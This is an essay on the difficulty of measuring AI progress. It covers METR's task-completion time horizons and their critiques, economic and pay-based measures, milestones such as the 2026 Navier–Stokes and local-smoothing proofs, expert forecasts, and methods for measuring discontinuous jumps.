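METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that contractors attempt most of them as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The contractors are professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long.

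An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and an automatic check decides whether each attempt passes. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Two Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed the data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the model's chance of success. A stronger model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so

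50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

Suppose a model has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by about 1.8. The same model has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 26 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR reports both horizons and finds that they have grown at similar rates.

The equation is a form of item response theory, but METR measures difficulty by how long people take, whereas the ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how badly AI models do on it. Human working time has a meaning outside the test and a true zero, so time horizons form a ratio scale of task length.

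Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model has an even chance of passing every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency throughout the data. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

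The time horizon also doesn't measure the total amount of work a model can do. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. By METR's definition, a long task can't easily be split among people. An example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

The times also depend on who does the work. METR's contractors come to each task without background knowledge, much like new employees. Lewis notes that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's own code. A task that takes a contractor two hours may therefore take someone who knows the project 12 minutes.

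### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

The method needs tasks that the best models often fail, and these have become scarce. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others. With so few long tasks, estimates of strong models' horizons are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

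METR published its next update on 20 November 2026, under a title that describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also reports that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

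The models did worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

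A working-week horizon therefore applies to tasks with clear instructions and a result a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct results, which is harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm. METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

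Horizons also differ between subjects. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and describes the resulting horizons as "benchmark-specific". They depend on the choice of human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts available for each model. A two-hour horizon in mathematics may therefore represent quite a different level of ability from a two-hour horizon in cybersecurity.

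In some fields, human time is hardly usable as a unit. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a model is about as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a ten-hour one, its time horizon means very little.

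### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Human time does predict AI success well on METR's own suite, taken as a whole. But METR's equation also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a curve f that can bend but never fall:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

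The best-fitting curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where the time a task takes people barely predicts how hard it is for AI. On METR's chart, the steps from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to 5 hours look equally large because both are tenfold, but according to Nguyen and Fithian, the first is much easier for AI.

Suppose a model passes 50% of two-minute tasks and 47% of half-hour tasks. Its horizon is two minutes. If its pass rate on half-hour tasks rose to 50%, its horizon would move to half an hour, although the model would do barely better on any kind of task.

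The curved version also predicted results better. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out some families of similar tasks, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing results. Their versions had better average scores than the straight line on all 12 measures, largely because of models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of those models, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

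Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time. On a similar scale, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than to Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. The straight line had in effect left out the flat stretch. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of software ability whose labels in minutes are wrong in places. It can still be used to compare models' software ability with little loss, but it may mislead readers about what a model with a 15-minute horizon can do.

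The same problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. Horizons could jump with little real improvement if difficulty rises slowly from one week to one month of human work, or progress could appear to stall if difficulty rises steeply.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertain times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because multiplying every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical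 difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts. If it did, the long tasks would appear shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. Checking this would require data on which experts attempted which tasks.

### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

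Even if times were measured perfectly, twice the horizon might not mean twice the capability. Lewis uses two consecutive Claude models to show that assuming it does can give strange results. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes (METR had corrected an error in its calculations since January), and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability rises in proportion to the horizon, the minor upgrade from 4.5 to 4.6 was a bigger advance (426 minutes) than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, the best model of late 2025 (293 minutes).

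Lewis admits this may be a "cheap shot". Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, its horizon is very uncertain, and at 80% reliability the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But other pairs give similar results. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than everything before it at both levels of reliability, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Any measure that keeps doubling behaves this way, since each doubling adds as much as the previous total. The gains would keep the same proportions with a different unit or zero.

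The time horizon doubled roughly six times between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.5, then 1.3 times between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, the second step is about a fifth as large as the first, although in minutes it is about one and a half times as large.

Lewis gives two reasons to prefer doublings. The first is that they closely track the percentage of METR's tasks that a model passes, with about one doubling for every 6 percentage points. On that basis, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be worth about 8 points. METR's more elaborate calculation therefore gives much the same result as converting the percentage of tasks passed to an exponential scale.

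The other reason concerns people. Studies of how long people take over tests suggest roughly this relationship:

log(time taken) = difficulty of the task − ability of the person

As a task gets steadily harder for someone, the time it takes grows exponentially. An adult can recall 7 × 8 in a second but might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do in an hour. Few people would say the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human times grow this way, the exponential growth of AI time horizons may come largely from how much longer people take on harder tasks, and models may be improving at a steady rate.

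But the data don't require this reading. Lewis accepts that our impressions of ability may be compressed in the same way as our hearing, which roughly follows the logarithm of loudness. In that case hours would be a more accurate measure than our impressions. A similar choice arises with the ECI scale, where a version that rises steadily and one that accelerates fit the scores equally well.

### Paying for work by the hour

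Counting in hours is practical because employers pay for them. A 12-hour task costs about two and a half times as much as a 5-hour task, so a model that can do the longer one may be worth more by the same ratio. On this view, an exponential rise in horizons is an exponential rise in economic usefulness, whether or not the models are becoming exponentially more intelligent. Lewis considers this reasonable but thinks it helps only a little.

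One difficulty is that a longer horizon adds only the tasks between the old limit and the new one. Suppose a company spends 40% of its paid hours on tasks of up to one hour, 15% on tasks of one to two hours and 45% on longer tasks. If a model could do everything up to its horizon and nothing beyond it, raising the horizon from one hour to two would increase the share of the work it could do from 40% to 55%. Doubling the horizon again might add more or less than 15 percentage points, depending on how much of the company's time goes to tasks of two to four hours.

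Evidence from real work is mixed. According to Lewis, horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies first found that AI slowed software engineers by about 20% and later that it sped them up by about 20%, with many caveats. Some engineers told Lewis they had stopped writing code by hand altogether, yet the horizon curve shows nothing unusual around when they stopped.

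*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Naam compared the 80% horizons on that work with horizons extrapolated from METR's results and the ECI. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The gap widened between June and October 2026.

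Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read a horizon of a day as the ability to do a day's office work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since it uses extrapolations and a different kind of work. Real requests are often vague, and some may be impossible for anyone, whereas METR removes faulty tasks from its suite.

A more direct approach is to measure how much human time a model saves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

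That figure measures how much better one model is than another in a unit that any employer understands. At $100 an hour, the newer model would save $360 on this task. However, the result comes from a pilot on only one task. Each new comparison also requires people to do the work again, which is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark.

### The speed-up of 2024

Time horizons and the ECI both appear to have started rising faster around 2024. When two independent measures show the same change, it is probably real. The table shows how METR's doubling time depends on which models the trend includes, using figures from METR's January update.

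| Models in the trend | 170-task suite | 228-task suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On both suites, the doubling time is shorter when the trend starts later. *METR Time Horizons* accepts that the speed-up is real and says horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers could increase their spending on this very quickly because they started from a low base. The essay therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 still amounts to growth of about tenfold a year.

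Lewis instead attributes the bend in both measures to how their tests fit together. The easiest quarter of METR's suite consists mainly of single actions that take a software engineer seconds or minutes. Most of the rest are longer tasks from a collection called HCAST. The trend steepens when models pass about 25% of the suite, where the short actions end and the HCAST tasks begin.

Lewis expects HCAST to separate models more sharply than the short actions do, because its tasks are chains of smaller actions, on which small gains per step add up. If so, steady improvement would look faster once models reach HCAST. Suppose a year of progress adds 6 percentage points on the short actions and 12 on HCAST, and models spend one year on each. At 6 points per doubling, the horizon would double once in the first year and twice in the second, although the models had improved at the same pace.

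METR's data give some support for this. The fitted curve predicts more success on short tasks than models actually have, and METR found a steeper trend when it used HCAST alone. Changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passes every short task actually lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. This suggests that a single curve doesn't fit the short and long tasks equally well.

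Lewis suspects that something similar happened to the ECI, because many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose tasks did not change in this way, showed no speed-up. An index based only on mathematics tests did show one, but Lewis thinks it was smaller than the ECI's. All but one of those tests date from 2024 or later, so the kind of test changed less. Lewis admits that this interpretation may reflect confirmation bias.

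If Lewis is right, the agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons adds little, since both would have moved to more discriminating tests at about the same time. But the timing also needs explaining. METR's trend would bend when models had mastered the short tasks, and the ECI's would bend when designers released many more discriminating benchmarks. Better models prompt designers to write harder tests, so the two events are connected, but they didn't have to happen in the same year. Better training methods could explain both bends.

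Figures from August 2025 are also hard to explain if the bend came only from the change of tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Most of the speed-up would then have come in 2025, when leading models were already well into the longer tasks. These figures are rough, however, because there were only a few models in each year.

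The slower trend before 2024 is uncertain as well. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the larger suite, so it reused their old horizons. When it retested two versions of GPT-4, their horizons fell by 35% and 57%, which helped shorten the doubling time since 2023. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis can't settle the dispute either, because it assumes that all tasks separate models equally sharply, an assumption that Lewis questions.

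On this evidence, a real speed-up is more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain. METR could test Lewis's explanation fairly easily by fitting separate slopes to the short actions and to HCAST, or by checking whether the trend still bends on HCAST alone. If the bend disappeared, the ECI would lose its main outside support on this point.

### Money

Money can put different kinds of work on one scale. Suppose a company finds that a 10-point gain on a coding test saves it $3,000 a month, while a 10-point gain on a mathematics test saves it $100. For that company, the coding gain is worth 30 times as much. A mathematics institute might find that the mathematics gain is worth more.

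Some benchmarks use paid work to get closer to measuring economic value. GDPval takes its tasks from occupations that contribute a great deal to the US economy, and judges compare AI work with human work. This allows models to be compared across very different jobs. But a model's win rate, like an Elo rating, doesn't show how much more valuable its work is.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work. Since each project has a price, the results can also be expressed in dollars, and the share of money earned may differ considerably from the share of projects completed. A model that completes three $100 projects and fails a $2,000 one has completed 75% of the projects but earned only 13% of the money.

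An accept-or-reject rule hides partial progress, as other all-or-nothing scores do, but it often matches what customers experience. Suppose a project is worth $200, failed work is worth nothing, and the AI costs $10 per attempt. If someone must spend another $40 checking each result, then

average gain per project = success rate × $200 − $50

A model that succeeds 20% of the time loses $10 per project, one that succeeds 50% of the time gains $50, and one that succeeds 80% of the time gains $110. The second model's score is two and a half times the first's, but the value goes from a small loss to a profit. The break-even success rate in this example is 25%, and it would be higher if checking cost more.

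Measuring models by what customers will pay for a better one removes the need to choose tasks. Lewis argues that willingness to pay shows how much an upgrade is worth, even if it doesn't show how much more capable the new model is. Small differences in ability can be worth enormous sums when the winner takes most of the rewards. Lewis's example is football, where the greatest players are only slightly faster or stronger than typical professionals but may earn many times as much.

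Willingness to pay also depends on the alternatives. If one model is worth $500 a month to a company and a free rival is worth $300, the company should pay up to $200 for the first. If the rival improves until it is worth $490, the company should pay no more than $10 for the first model, even though that model is as capable as before.

AI itself can change prices, which makes comparisons over time harder. Suppose a translation costs $200 when only people can do it and $20 once AI can. A hundred AI translations are worth $20,000 at the old price and $2,000 at the new one. Using old prices can make AI's contribution look enormous, while using current prices can make it look smaller as AI improves. Economists call the difficulty of choosing between such prices an index number problem.

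Economic measures also tend to lag behind capability. Lewis suggests that earlier models might have been good enough to transform programming, but that products and working habits took time to catch up. Some of the first gains may not have appeared in output, because engineers used AI to make their work less unpleasant before they used it to work faster. Revenue and investment at AI companies have risen roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to detect. Revenue can also overstate real value if companies subsidise their customers or finance one another's purchases.

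Lewis still considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI's overall progress, mainly because their importance is clear. It is much easier to see why it would matter if unemployment doubled than if the ECI reached 300. But an indicator that moves only after companies have reorganised their work may come too late to give early warning of such a change.

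## Why milestones resist comparison

People who want earlier warning than economic indicators give can track milestones, as Lizka recommends. A milestone can be exactly what people care about, such as an AI proving an important theorem or running a shop's refund desk unsupervised. It needs no unit, and it suits yes-or-no decisions. For example, a shop owner deciding whether to let an AI agent approve refunds needs to know whether customers can trick it, which an ECI score of 166 doesn't show.

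Setting milestones in advance also makes them harder to dismiss afterwards. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman describes a familiar cycle. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a program passes it, and people who understand how the program works decide that the test never required intelligence. Newman prefers milestones that track AI's effect on the world, whether or not anyone calls the AI intelligent.

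### Newman's criteria and two common failures

Newman has four criteria for milestones. People should be able to judge easily whether a system has reached one. Reaching it should indicate a real effect on the economy or society. The milestone should bear directly on the question people care about. A system shouldn't be able to reach it through a fluke or a trick.

Many past milestones were proxies, meaning easier tests that stood in for the real question. People used chess as a proxy for reasoning, but a search program with some rules of thumb could play well without any general ability to reason. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers, while lacking the memory and reliable reasoning that legal practice requires. Newman thinks such proxies fail because a chessboard or an exam booklet contains everything relevant to the task. This makes the tests easy to score,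 but it also allows solutions that don't work anywhere else.

Realistic tasks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Hundreds of experts helped model GDPval's tasks on real professional work. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that models matched industry experts on GDPval soon after its release, while AI's economic effects remained muted.

Newman calls a trick success a degenerate solution. His example is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book that a program called Racter wrote in 1984. Anyone who had chosen "an AI publishes a work of fiction" as a milestone would have to say that AI reached it that year. But Racter was a simple special-purpose program, and its writing interested people only because a computer had produced it.

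To avoid proxies, Newman turns to real work, which causes a different problem. Suppose an open-source software project has 100 open requests for changes, and a new AI can handle 40 of them. Once the maintainers use it, only the 60 requests it can't handle remain, so its score falls from 40% to 0% although it is as capable as before. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting". One of his readers suggested measuring the share of completed requests that AI had handled without help. That would show the combined effect of all the AI tools in use, but it could not be used to assess a particular new model.

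Newman concluded that only two of his own proposals met every criterion: acing the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and having a robot do the laundry in a house it has never seen. The Putnam is an odd choice because its problems have known answers, which makes it a proxy for mathematical research, much as the bar exam is a proxy for legal practice.

### Which of Newman's milestones AI has reached

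AI has clearly reached one of the harder milestones on Newman's list, creating new mathematical theorems. He required a general system to produce results that would impress people regardless of who had produced them, with enough variety to rule out luck. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions by August 2026, and formal proof checkers had confirmed the results. AI settled better-known problems that autumn. The Putnam is very probably within reach too, since several AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

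Newman also proposed the milestone of completing a software project that would take a skilled programmer x hours, but didn't specify x. Even if x is eight, whether AI has reached the milestone depends on what counts as being able to do such a project. METR's suite has 19 software tasks that METR estimates would take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and a web browser, which would take a person weeks or months. They could do so because the requirements for such programs are unusually precise. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the same pattern.

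The remaining milestones are harder to settle. Newman's executive assistant milestone is met only if "significant numbers" of people rely on one, and he gave no figure. In August, Cotra could not find a clear public case of an AI organising even a child's birthday party from start to finish, which suggests that a full assistant was still some way off. There is no agreed judge of what makes a good novel, and Cotra still thought agents' writing was poor. No result as clear as the mathematical ones has settled the laundry milestone.

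### What a list of passes shows

A milestone shows whether a system met a threshold, but not how far above or below it the system is. Someone who knows only that a high jumper cleared a two-metre bar can't tell whether the margin was one centimetre or thirty.

More milestones help only a little. Suppose that ten milestones in one subject run from easiest to hardest, and that any system that has reached one has also reached all the easier ones. Researchers call this a Guttman scale, after the social scientist Louis Guttman, who described it in the 1940s. If θ is a system's ability and T₁ < T₂ < … < T₁₀ are the levels of ability that the milestones require, then

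system reaches milestone i if θ ≥ Tᵢ

A system that has reached nine milestones has an ability between T₉ and T₁₀, and one that has reached all ten is above T₁₀, so the second is more capable. But the results don't show how far the tenth threshold is above the ninth. Every pass and failure would be the same if the two were at 9 and 10 or at 9 and 900. Allowing for some luck doesn't help, since Mokken scaling does that and, as Lewis points out, still gives only the order.

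Milestones from different fields usually don't form even a Guttman scale. The best AI systems of August 2026 could solve every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was unclear whether they could organise a birthday party. Many parents can organise the party but can't solve the problems. Each has reached a milestone that the other may not have, so we can't tell from these milestones which is more capable overall. We could only tell if one had reached every milestone the other had, and at least one more.

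Counting milestones instead can mislead, because the count depends on which milestones are listed and how they are divided. In an earlier version of the essay, Newman imagined a robot that matches human champions at downhill skiing, then tennis, gymnastics and swimming. It seems close to completing the list of Olympic sports, but it has not learned any team sport or any sport with physical contact between opponents. If a list had 20 individual sports and five team sports, the robot could complete 80% of it without being able to cooperate. Listing each swimming event separately would raise its count even if it had learned nothing new.

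Newman proposes working out which abilities AI lacks and choosing milestones that require them. In 2023 he listed long-term memory, exploratory work, creative insight and robust reasoning. Passing a milestone chosen this way is more informative, but only if the list of missing abilities is right.

### Navier–Stokes and local smoothing

OpenAI's mathematical results of autumn 2026 were milestones by almost any standard, but they are just as hard to compare as benchmarks are. On 8 September, the company announced that its agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* explains that the problem is essentially a yes-or-no question, which a mathematician must settle by either proving that the equations always have smooth solutions or finding one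 case where they don't. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes it as one of six problems that remained from a list the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. Human mathematicians did not settle the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions until 2025.

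AI proved both Navier–Stokes and local smoothing, but that alone doesn't show which was the larger step. The answer depends on the measure used. Navier–Stokes was far more famous and carried a prize, while local smoothing settled more of the questions that specialists in its field were working on. A tally of solved problems could count local smoothing as one milestone, level with Navier–Stokes, or as three, well ahead of it.

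It isn't clear when AI solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's proof applies to a fluid under a smooth outside force. The Clay Institute's statement of the problem includes such a force, but Scientific American reports that most experts leave it out because they assumed it made no difference to whether the equations break down. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Someone thinking of the version without a force might date the milestone to November. If the milestone also required an AI to work alone, the November proof might not count.

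Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians say they aren't learning much from the proof. If they wanted the problem solved mainly because they expected to learn about fluids along the way, AI has reached the milestone without delivering what made it valuable, though that could change as people study the proof.

### Comparing milestones by date

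People most often compare milestones by when AI reached them, but those dates also depend on when somebody tried. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. The company then used a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. Without the rumours, the same model might have solved Navier–Stokes months later. The six weeks between the Navier–Stokes solution and the proof of local smoothing are therefore almost no evidence about which was harder.

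Forecasts avoid this problem by asking experts when AI will be able to do something, whether or not anyone tries. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15% of those invited. They asked about 39 tasks and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. Each researcher considered four tasks and gave three years for each, each with a probability, so each task received about 250 estimates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set and averaged the curves.

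The tasks that researchers expected to take longest included these:

| Task | Years from 2023 until an even chance |
|---|---|
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 22 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 27 |

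These numbers measure how long researchers expected to wait for AI to do each task, so they don't compare wiring and mathematics by ability alone. The expected wait also depends on the hardware a task needs and how much effort researchers expected laboratories to put in. The researchers were also badly wrong about the last task, since they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem and it took about three. A result this surprising doesn't necessarily reflect an equally large step in ability.

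The expected order of milestones may have been wrong too. Researchers thought AI would routinely produce publishable theorems five years before it solved a famous problem. AI has since solved a famous problem, but it is still open to dispute whether it has reached the theorem milestone, which requires it to choose the theorems as well as prove them, and to do so routinely.

The way a question is phrased can move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, researchers forecast a 50% chance within 17 years under the first wording and within 34 years under the second. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. Adamczewski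 (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that combining the answers into a single curve also requires several judgement calls. The order of the 39 tasks may be more reliable than the gaps between them, since Grace and colleagues used both wordings for every task and gave them equal weight.

Forecasters also disagree about what counts as solving a Millennium Prize Problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on regular surveys of 339 experts. Its question is whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of these problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, sets a stricter test and had 17 forecasters.

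| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI solves a famous problem "without more input from humans" | Even chance by about 2050 |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | AI solves one or substantially helps | 60% chance by 2040 |
| Metaculus | AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Even chance by December 2035 |

OpenAI's September result clearly passes the panel's test. It probably passes Grace and colleagues' test, although Quanta Magazine describes the agents as both autonomous and under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. It can't pass the Metaculus test until a journal publishes it. The strictest wording had the earliest forecast, which shows how much the forecasts depend on who made them and when.

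### Years of earlier progress in one jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a technological breakthrough by how many years of ordinary progress it equals. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention now raises it to 800, the 200-unit gain took five years instead of the 100 it would have taken at the old rate, so it came 95 years early.

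Measuring a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate gives very different inventions a common unit. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to book production, and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century. Only ten events produced a jump of a century or more from a trend clear enough to make the jump convincing. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so such events are probably rarer in technology generally.

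The size of a jump measured in years depends on how slow progress was beforehand. In the history of how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic, Columbus's second voyage, at an average of 5.8 knots, counts as a jump of 1,465 years. The first intercontinental missile, at about 10,000 knots, counts as a jump of about 500 years. Few people would call the voyage the greater advance in speed, but it scores higher because so little had changed in the centuries before it.

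The unit also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier records. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if warships had been growing exponentially. On a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead. The choice of measure matters too. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but no clear improvement in energy per dollar.

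Some famous moments in AI hardly stand out in performance data. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, did not represent more than ten years of progress at the rate of the previous two years. The best chess programs' ratings contained no jump of that size between 1984 and 2018. Deep Blue beat the world champion during that period, although the ratings cover programs for ordinary computers, not Deep Blue itself. A milestone can therefore be dramatic even when ability is rising steadily, just as a pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden.

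The method gives no useful answer for a pure first, where a measure has always been zero and then becomes one, because no amount of ordinary progress would have produced the change. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* accepts that such a step counts as infinitely many years of progress and treats these cases separately. "Has AI proved this conjecture?" is a measure of this kind, so the method would give Navier–Stokes and local smoothing the same infinite score.

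### Human time and computing cost

METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, which works well for tasks that people have finished, but nobody had finished these proofs. Mathematicians had 26 years to win the Clay Institute's prize for Navier–Stokes, but that isn't a measure of working time, because most of them spent nearly all of those years on other things, and nobody knows how much longer they would have needed.

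Human time is also a doubtful measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Cotra argues that most projects lasting months or years are collections of shorter tasks that several people could do at once, though a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture may be an exception. One of Cotra's colleagues has therefore proposed measuring how long a large team would take.

Which of two tasks counts as harder can depend on whether we measure individual time or team time. Suppose one programmer would need 1,000 hours to build an online shop, but a team could finish it in 120 because the parts are largely separate. Suppose also that a proof would take one mathematician 400 hours, and extra people wouldn't speed it up. The shop is then harder by individual time, but the proof is harder by team time.

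Computing cost can be measured even when nobody has done the task before. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars" and took roughly 10,000 agents. Each of GPT-6 Astra's solutions to the FrontierMath Erdős problems cost far less, which fits the view that Navier–Stokes was harder.

The cost of solving a problem may not reflect its difficulty, because a company that wants an answer within a week may pay for far more agents than the problem requires. Costs also fall as chips and models improve, so a problem solved in 2027 may look easier than an equally hard one solved in 2026. To compare difficulty by cost, someone would have to run the same model on both problems many times, under the same rules and without access to the known solutions.

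### Adjustable thresholds

Some proposals are meant to combine a milestone's clear meaning with a benchmark's finer measurement. Newman's open-source milestone can use any percentage of requests handled as its threshold. Thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% form a perfect Guttman scale, because a system that handles half the requests must also handle a tenth of them. But reporting the highest percentage each system reaches turns the milestone back into a benchmark score. The steps between scores are then as hard to compare as before, and the supply of requests still changes as AI improves.

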